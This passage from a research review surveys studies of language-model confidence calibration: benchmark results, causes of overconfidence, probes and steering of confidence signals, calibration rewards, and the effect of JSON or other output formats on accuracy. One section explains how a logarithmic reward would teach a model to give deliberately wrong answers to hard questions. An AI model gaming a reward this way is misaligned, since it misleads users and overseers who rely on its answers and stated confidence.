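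Later studies with other agents also mostly find overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a command-line task and forecast their chance of completing it. Forecasts from GLM-5.2, a large open model, were 13 points too high on one set of tasks and 15 points too high on a harder set. Those from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, were 38 and 41 points too high. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

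The clearest exception is in *AgentTime* (2026), where models wrote a program and then predicted its score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and predicted high scores even for programs that failed. Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it predicted 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. This may be progress, but the procedure may also explain some of the difference, because the two older models made their predictions in the same turn as the work and Opus 5 made its predictions in a separate turn. A model that underrates good programs may still fail to spot bad ones. On a task involving the source code of the PHP language, two models predicted about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

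The largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy for a recent model comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then attempt them. After they removed problems that were already solved or had no clear true-or-false form, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved nine of the 87 (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs.

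The model solved nine of the 87 research problems, but the forecasts were less accurate as probabilities than a flat 10% for every problem. Their Brier score was 0.351, where lower is better, and the flat forecast would have scored 0.09. They were of some use for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with those 17.

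The design limits what this result shows in two ways. The model picked problems that it rated above 50%, and selecting this way favours problems whose chances it overestimated. Also, a single argument solved some closely related problems, so the nine successes amount to fewer than nine independent ones.

### Models released since mid-2026

On shorter tasks, the accuracy of several of the latest models is much closer to their stated confidence, and the Claude models often do best in the available tests. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compares 19 general language models on 15 text-classification tasks. Claude Opus 5 had a median ECE of 0.066, Claude Fable 5.1 0.073 and Claude Sonnet 5 0.075. The other 16 were all above 0.157. These results are encouraging for classification, a common use of structured outputs, but the interval for Opus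 5 is 0.046 to 0.137, and a model with a low median ECE can still be poorly calibrated on some tasks.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), agents answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost every answer between 90 and 100. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Accepting only answers rated 90 or higher would therefore let through nearly all of its answers, including most of its errors. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale and was close to calibrated, though it became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

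*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) gives a more detailed comparison on a harder task. Models had to name the person who wrote a text, and mostly could not.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong at 80% confidence or more, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
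| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

Four of the five models stated confidence within 8 points of their accuracy, whereas the older pattern would have been to state 80% or 90% even with accuracy this low. Their stated confidence also distinguished better answers from worse ones. Opus 5.5 stated 25% or more for 18.1% of its answers, and 76.2% of those were right, so it was underconfident on answers it had some basis for. GPT-6.1 Sol stated 25% or more for 16.0% of its answers, and 52.2% of those were right. It probably matters that naming an author from a single text is obviously hard, whereas an extraction task with a subtle trap gives no obvious sign of its difficulty.

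*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), however, tested six leading models on a narrow task, judging an author's age. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or inversely related to it. Average confidence still differed widely and consistently between models, so on this task a confidence score was a better indication of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right.

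### Predictors of good calibration

In these studies, difficulty is the best predictor of how closely stated confidence tracks accuracy. The pattern appears across question sets, within LifeEval, and between easy and hard sets of agent tasks, in models of very different sizes. It is hard to apply because a developer often doesn't know in advance which records are hard for the model. Testing the confidence field separately on cases known to be difficult partly solves this problem.

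Reasoning before the reply also seems to help. In LifeEval, the five models that Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The correlation between stated and real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The reasoning models also rounded less, with multiples of 5 making up 61% of their numbers, compared with 91% for the chat models. The two groups differ in other ways, including size. ConfidenceBench provides a cleaner comparison because it tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Going from low to standard effort improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.117, but high effort, at 0.121, did not improve it further.

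The evidence that larger models are better calibrated is mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that the larger Claude Opus had a better Brier score than the smaller Claude Sonnet in every release. But Brier scores reward accuracy as well as calibration, and by ECE, Sonnet was better calibrated than Opus in version 4.5 (0.110 against 0.141). The smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano also had better Brier scores than the full GPT-5 at low effort. The evidence for an effect of size is stronger for very small models, as the results for Qwen3.5-9B and on MMLU-Pro show.

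Newer models do not always report their confidence more reliably. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. Within one product line, newer versions tended to improve. The Brier score of Claude Opus fell from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three releases, and Sonnet also improved with each release. However, expected calibration error (ECE) rose between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 before it fell.

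Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration. On Humanity's Last Exam, two models with accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4% have calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. The models with an accuracy below 10% all have errors of 69 points or more, partly because a model that is nearly always wrong has more room to be overconfident. In LifeEval, guesses by Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had average probabilities of 53.0% and 53.8% of being within the margin, but the models' ECEs were 0.267 and 0.025. A developer who replaces one model with another of the same accuracy can't assume that the old confidence threshold still works.

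## Why is stated confidence usually too high, and can training correct it?

Most of the models in these tests stated too much confidence, partly because of how developers grade and train models and partly because of how a model produces the confidence number. Researchers have also tried training models directly to state accurate confidence, with mixed results.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, so a model that maximises its expected score never abstains.

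*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that confident false answers persist largely because developers tune their models to do well on tests that give no credit for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines are scored this way, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. If two models take such a test, and both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance on each of the other 40, the one that abstains on those 40 scores 60 with no errors. The one that guesses ranks higher, with an average of 64 correct answers and 36 errors.

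Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and take off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score of an answer is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, and one with a 95% chance scores 0.5. (For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty should be 3 points. The paper gives 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) Kalai and colleagues want this rule added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because one more test for false answers would have little influence when so many other tests reward guessing.

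The argument shows what the grading rewards, but not how strongly it has shaped any particular model. It also concerns whether to answer, which is a slightly different problem from what number to put in a confidence field. If the grade depends only on the answer, a right answer earns 1 point whether the confidence field contains 0.55 or 0.99, so the grade doesn't push the number up or down.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to stated confidence under such a grade. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the HotpotQA dataset using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But AUROC was 0.50 after training, and the figures fit a model that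 states 100% confidence for practically every answer, so ECE fell only because more of those answers were right.

On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% before and 53.9% after) and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B. After training on maths with a right-or-wrong reward, ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.32 on maths and rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on general questions. So training for correctness alone makes calibration somewhat worse wherever it doesn't improve the answers. But this training can't fully explain the overconfidence, because Damani and colleagues' model already stated about 93% confidence on average before it, judging by the model's accuracy and ECE.

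### Training on human preferences

Companies also train chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then makes the chat model more likely to produce replies that the second model rates highly. If people prefer assured replies to hedged ones, even when the assured replies are wrong, this training will favour assurance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that the training rewards confident responses regardless of correctness. Damani and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues' *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025) for a similar effect, and so do Miao and Ungar in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026).

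Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which shows that the model's token probabilities for the options A to D matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Tian and colleagues found that, in chat models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. Preference training may therefore harm the calibration of token probabilities more than that of stated confidence.

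Miao and Ungar found that the untuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stated average confidence of 66% and 45% on maths problems. The instruction-tuned versions, which developers train to follow requests, both stated about 88%. For Mistral-7B the two averages were almost the same, 65% and 63%. The comparison is loose because Miao and Ungar don't specify the question set for the tuned results, and because instruction tuning usually includes imitation of sample replies as well as preference training. A tuned model may also be right more often, which would justify part of the increase. These results are consistent with preference training inflating stated confidence, but they don't show that it is the cause.

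### Confidence stored beside the answer

At each token, every layer of a language model updates a long list of numbers, called activations, and the model computes probabilities for the next token from the final list. With an open model, researchers can read these numbers and change them partway through the computation.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model computes its confidence, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and, further on, the word "Confidence" and a colon. The model then had to choose a confidence class without reasoning in writing. It could compute its confidence at the colon, or compute it just after the answer, store it at the line break and retrieve it at the colon. Since a model can't look ahead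 in a text, they argue that a confidence signal at the line break must have formed without the request, which comes later.

They first took the average difference between activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases and added it at one position, a technique known as steering. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token after the line break had no effect. The order of the layers suggests that the signal forms beside the answer and then moves to the colon. Steering alone can't establish this, because it shows that an artificial change moves the number but doesn't show that the model normally relies on that signal.

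Another experiment tested whether the stored signal is enough to produce the stated confidence. The researchers replaced the answer's input with an average from 100 other cases, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence. Restoring them at the colon alone brought back nearly all of it in the late layers, but this result is less informative because the model generates the confidence word directly from that position.

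When Kumaran and colleagues instead left the answer intact and averaged out the activations at the line break, this only partly disrupted the stated confidence. So the line break contributes, but the model can also produce the same number in other ways. They accept that stored confidence may be one of several overlapping mechanisms.

The line break might also hold only the content of the answer. To test this, researchers copied its activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence case with a different question. The stated confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it. Both changes were larger than those caused by swaps between cases of equal confidence, which is good evidence that the line break carries information about confidence itself.

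The stored signal also explained differences in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as a richer evaluation of how good the answer is. This result alone doesn't establish that, because a signal can predict the model's stated confidence without predicting whether the answer is right. In this test, the stated confidence was moderately informative, with an AUROC of 0.71.

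There is supporting evidence from Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, but the methods require access to activations, which most commercial providers don't give. If the same mechanism operates when a model fills in a JSON record, the confidence value is largely settled before the model reaches that field.

### An accuracy signal that the stated number misses

Miao and Ungar looked for information about accuracy that a model's stated confidence leaves out. They had Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer each question 50 times to measure each model's success rate per question. They then fitted a probe, a linear formula that predicts this rate from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. At one layer of Qwen, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate, although the prompt didn't mention confidence. Another probe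 predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen, the cosine between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction stayed below 0.04 at every layer. A change in the activations that raises the accuracy estimate therefore has almost no effect on the predicted confidence number.

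In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to right angles, so the result means only that these two directions are no more aligned than chance would make them. Miao and Ungar checked this with groups of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the groups was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 degrees for random groups. The signals can still vary together across questions, and the strongest correlation between the two groups at any layer was 0.40.

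A probe also shows only that a formula can extract the information, not that the model uses it. Miao and Ungar's probes therefore support the claim that the information is present, but they don't establish the stronger conclusion Miao and Ungar draw, that overconfidence is a failure to read out what the model has already computed.

They also compared the directions when a single prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, using the average difference between high and low cases instead of probes. The cosine reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence and −0.63 when it asked for both. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But their prompt asked for the confidence before the solution, and they read the activations before the model had written anything, so the reversal comes from asking for both rather than from written reasoning. It still matters for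 structured outputs, because prompts for them usually request both in one reply.

Their correction has two stages. The probe first estimates the success rate for a question. The software then steers the activations by the amount that, on validation questions, had produced that confidence on average. The ECE on maths problems fell in all three models:

| | Stated confidence | After steering | Reduction |
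|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, although the improvements in their figures range from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold. The errors can't be compared with those for single records, because each confidence is an average over 50 ratings and each accuracy is an average over 50 solutions. The ratings also come from a separate run in which the model doesn't solve the problem, so they apply to the question and not to a particular answer.

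A developer who can read a model's activations could write the probe's estimate directly into the confidence field, without steering. The comparison doesn't include this simpler method, so it doesn't show that steering adds anything for a user. The steering result is mainly useful as scientific evidence that this direction controls the stated number. It is also unclear whether the findings hold for models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

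### Confidence and the decision to commit

If stated confidence contains information beyond token probability but follows accuracy poorly, that information must be about something other than accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that this information reflects whether the model will commit to its answer.

Eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2 Think, answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". The earlier prompts didn't mention this choice. Kumaran then calculated how well the confidence ratings predicted both the choice and whether the answer was correct.

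Stated confidence predicted the model's choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. The gap was about as large in reasoning models as in the others. The token probability of the chosen option showed no such gap. In the four models without reasoning, it also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

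Stated confidence could predict whether a model commits to an answer better than it predicts correctness, even if it were only an honest report of the model's internal estimate of correctness. This would happen if the model committed whenever that estimate was above some threshold. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model committed (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether it was correct (0.49). If the remainder had been further evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both.

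This test depends on token probability being a good measure of the model's evidence. That is doubtful for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long text. For these models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two.

The activations just after the answer gave a similar result. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on these activations had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain, but only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. The model had not yet received the prompt about committing. Steering along a direction for stated confidence also changed how often the model later abstained.

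"Commitment" may be too specific a name for what the confidence and the choice have in common. Both are judgements by the same model about the same answer, so a familiar topic or fluent wording could raise both. Either way, if a developer adds a field for whether the answer is good enough to show, it will probably agree with the confidence field more often than either agrees with the facts.

### A reward for honest confidence

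Damani and colleagues' remedy is to include the stated confidence in the reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q, each in a marked field. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

R = y − (q − y)²

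A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is:

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score, the expected reward is highest when the model reports the true chance p, which makes the last term zero and leaves p². For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 if the model states 0.30 and −0.33 if it states 0.95. Under the plain right-or-wrong reward, the average would be 0.30 in both cases.

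Because p² rises with p, the model earns most by choosing the answer that is most likely to be correct. If one answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and another has a 0.4 chance, honest reports earn 0.36 and 0.16. The model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0, but that earns 0, which is less than p² for any answer with some chance of being right.

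Some proper scoring rules lack this property. The logarithmic score, for example, adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If an answer has an even chance of being right, honestly reporting 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a certainly wrong answer at zero confidence. The same is true whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%, so this reward would teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers to hard questions. The squared error avoids this because its penalty can't exceed 1.

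Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The model received eight paragraphs with each question, but for two thirds of the questions one or both relevant paragraphs were missing. The table compares the result with other sources of confidence. The three middle rows all use answers from the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
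|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same answers, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Same answers, separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

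RLCR almost removed the calibration error on HotpotQA and improved discrimination, while lowering accuracy by 0.9 points. But uncertainty was unusually easy to recognize on these questions, because the model can detect a missing paragraph. On the six other sets, the expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.21, half of what it was before training. A developer who needs a confidence of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of being correct therefore can't rely on such a model for unfamiliar tasks.

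Token probability still ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than the trained confidence did. But token probability was badly calibrated, probably because the model had already reached an answer in its reasoning and then copied it with a probability near 1.

### Better calibration without better ranking

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination in this test, but in other training runs calibration improved while discrimination got worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* tracked Qwen3-8B as it was trained on maths problems with three methods of this kind, including RLCR. Calibration error (ECE) fell from about 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC, which measures discrimination, also fell, from about 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

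Calibration training doesn't always harm discrimination, though. The figures above were measured during training. In the final tests, on eight maths benchmarks, four of the five methods in the study had a higher AUROC than the untrained model. RLCR, for example, went from 0.72 to 0.82. The difference may be because the three training runs kept only questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, while the benchmarks also contain very easy and very hard questions, which are easier to tell apart.

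The reward doesn't force this trade-off, because squared error is the Brier score, which also rewards discrimination. But reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model produces. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of their answers were wrong.

The paper proves that the push towards any one confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it:

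push on a value = its probability × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 98% of its attempts and 0.30 in the other 2%. Counting only the squared error, the expected reward is −0.63 for stating 0.95 and −0.21 for stating 0.30, and the average is −0.62. The training signal towards 0.30 is how often the model states it multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the signal would be 0.106, about 13 times as large.

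The model rarely states low confidence, so it learns slowly from those values. It can reduce the penalty sooner by lowering its usual high value somewhat for right and wrong answers alike. This brings its average confidence closer to its accuracy but doesn't improve how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. After RLCR training, the model's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

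The proposed fix, CalibSFT, gives the model practice using the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 replies to each training question and replace the confidence stated in each reply with a target. The target is halfway between the share of the 50 replies that were right and the reply's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, right replies get a target of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.20. Right replies therefore get higher targets than wrong ones, while the average target, 0.40, still matches the success rate.

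Many questions were so easy or so hard that all 50 replies were right or all were wrong, which made 61% of the targets exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore drew 349 examples for each of 100 target values. The model learned the confidence number from all these replies, but learned the reasoning and the answer only from the correct ones, so that it wasn't trained to repeat its own mistakes.

| Qwen3-8B | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | General ECE | General AUROC |
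|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Combining CalibSFT with RLCR gave the best results on all four measures and slightly higher average accuracy than RLCR alone. Adding CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC for each of the other four methods. But CalibSFT alone made the ranking of general questions worse than before training, so practice on maths examples didn't fully carry over. Even the combination had an average gap of 18 points on general questions.

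### A failed attempt on Gemma 3

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how training fails without examples of low confidence. Cacioli used Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions but answered only 57.2% of them correctly. He registered the procedure and success criteria before collecting any evaluation data.

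The model gave ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions. The number of right answers set the confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then fine-tuned the model on its most frequent answer to each question and the confidence target. The registered plan included only the 1,107 questions whose most frequent answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers.

Training made the confidence worse, lowering AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509. Accuracy also dropped by 7.6 points, and the registered rules required the study to stop. The filter was probably the cause. On 85% of the questions, the model had been either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, so removing the wrong answers left almost only targets of 95%, which the model could fit by stating 95% every time.

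Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control with the same answers but randomly shuffled confidence targets, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain depended on the targets matching the questions. After training, the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so both were off by 17 to 18 points. A developer could correct this by relabelling the two values as 22% and 77%.

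But accuracy on the trivia questions again fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. One likely cause is that the second Gemma run trained the model to reproduce 893 wrong answers, which CalibSFT avoids. The AUROC gain may come partly from the changed answers, if the new mistakes were easier to recognise. Cacioli used one model and one random seed, and chose the second procedure after seeing the first one fail, so the improvement needs a new registered test.

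## Does a required format make the answers worse?

Asking a model to answer in a structured record may change the answer that its confidence field describes. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that language models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to reason inside a JSON record than in ordinary prose. The company dottxt, which makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines, replied in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained runs was unfair. Lijin's *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence* argues against structured outputs but accepts dottxt's criticism as "entirely valid".

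Moving from prose to a record usually means that the prompt asks for a format, and the software may also enforce it with constrained decoding. Three works from 2026 try to separate the effects of asking and enforcing, and they appear to contradict each other.

### The request and the constraint, tested separately

Lee and colleagues asked models the same questions with no required format, with a prompt that asked for a format, and with that prompt plus constrained decoding. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and four commercial ones. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles.

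On average, the request lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and the constraint lowered it by a further 1.6. The researchers found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and the request alone produced the effect in 36 of those. The constraint raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

The grading was lenient. If a reply broke the format, the software still searched the text for an answer, and for the maths problems a second language model judged whether the answer was correct. The unconstrained scores therefore include correct answers that an ordinary program could not have read. This is a sensible way to measure reasoning, but it leaves out the main benefit of the constraint, which is that ordinary programs can read the output.

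Asking for a structured format may make answers worse by shortening the model's visible reasoning. In about 110,000 pairs of replies, 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the prose ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers that were right in prose most often became wrong when the format had greatly shortened or lengthened the reply. In the groups with the largest changes in length, over 40% of them became wrong. Most of the loss in accuracy remained even when the prompt included worked examples and a description of the schema.

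Asking for LaTeX also made the writing worse. It lowered the quality scores of five models by 5 to 16 points, as judged by a language model. The scores hardly changed when Lee and colleagues removed the markup and had the judge score only the prose.

When the prompt asked for a format, average accuracy on the reasoning tasks rose by 1.2 to 2.5 points for three of the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Enforcing JSON did not lower the three newer models' accuracy on average either, but enforcing XML reduced GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on maths from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it for JSON and that this did not carry over to other formats.

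For the open models, separating the reasoning from the record recovered most of the loss. One method has the model answer in prose, then convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think before it wrote the record improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11, and it didn't help with writing tasks. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, which may be too slow or expensive for some products.

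### Evidence that the constraint costs more

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reaches the opposite conclusion from a smaller experiment. The experiment tested three open models, with their thinking mode switched off, on 200 grade-school maths problems and repeated each run with five random seeds.

| Accuracy | Prose | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
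| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON raised two models' scores and lowered Llama's by 3.4 points. Enforcing the format then lowered Llama's score by another 25.3 points and the other two models' scores by 1.2 and 4.4. Verma concludes that the constraint causes the loss and that the size of the loss depends on the model, but this conclusion depends heavily on the Llama result. The other two models still scored higher with enforced JSON than with prose, and Verma describes the gpt-oss result as noisy.

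Comparisons between prose and a required format can easily go wrong. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B appeared to score only 27.2% in prose because thinking mode was on and its reasoning hit the token limit before it reached an answer.

### A proof that the constraint does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that blocking invalid tokens can't lower accuracy if everything else stays the same. They fix the prompt and the reasoning and look only at the final answer. At each step t along the correct answer, let Zₜ be the share of the model's probability that lies on permitted tokens. Rescaling divides by that share at every step, so over an answer of T tokens:

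p(correct answer, constrained) = p(correct answer) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z is never greater than 1, so dividing by it either leaves the probability of the correct answer unchanged or raises it. For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.54 and the constraint removes 0.10 of the probability at one step, the correct answer's probability rises to 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 0.60. The result also holds if the software always picks the most likely token, because a correct token that was already the most likely remains so after the software removes other tokens.

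The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer, and that the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning are the same with and without the constraint. The assumption about reasoning is the hardest to meet, because a constraint on the whole reply also affects the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues treat that case separately and conclude that the constraint can make answers better or worse.

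In their experiments, a reply counts as wrong if it doesn't match the required format, even if the answer inside it is right. For example, a correct JSON object inside a Markdown code block fails. Under this rule, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on grade-school maths when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7% when the software enforced it. The model could evidently solve the problems without enforcement, because it scored 82.9% when it reasoned in prose and then wrote a short JSON answer.

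Enforcing a format changed little when replies already followed it. Llama 3 8B, asked to reason in prose and then join the last letters of four names, scored 53.6% with or without the format constraint. A stricter rule that the answer must have exactly four letters raised this to 71.0%. In one case, a model had listed the letters o, y, a and a but written "oya", and the rule changed the answer to "oyaa". Such rules only work where the developer knows the answer's format in advance. They also remove a warning sign, because a three-letter answer would have shown that something was wrong.

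### Can all three results be true?

Differences in grading explain much of the apparent conflict between the three results. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each, such as two-step sums and tracking who holds a key. Ray scored each reply under both grading rules.

| | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid records | 61.5% | 100% |
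| Right answers in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answers in a valid record | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid records with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The constraint lowered the score by 8.7 points if a right answer in a broken record counts, as it did for Lee and colleagues, and by 1.0 point if only valid records count, as they did for Nguyen and colleagues. The second figure is the relevant one for a program that can't repair broken records. The type of failure also matters, because a broken record raises an error that the program can catch, while a valid record with a wrong answer raises no error.

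The other part of the explanation is whether the model still has room to reason. On the four-name task, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% when it reasoned in prose before a constrained answer, but only 2.0% when its whole reply had to be JSON, even though the JSON included a reasoning field. Without the constraint, the JSON version scored 0%, most likely because no reply had the required form. By Nguyen and colleagues' rule, the constraint therefore produced a small gain. A lenient grader might have found many correct answers in those invalid replies and reported a large loss.

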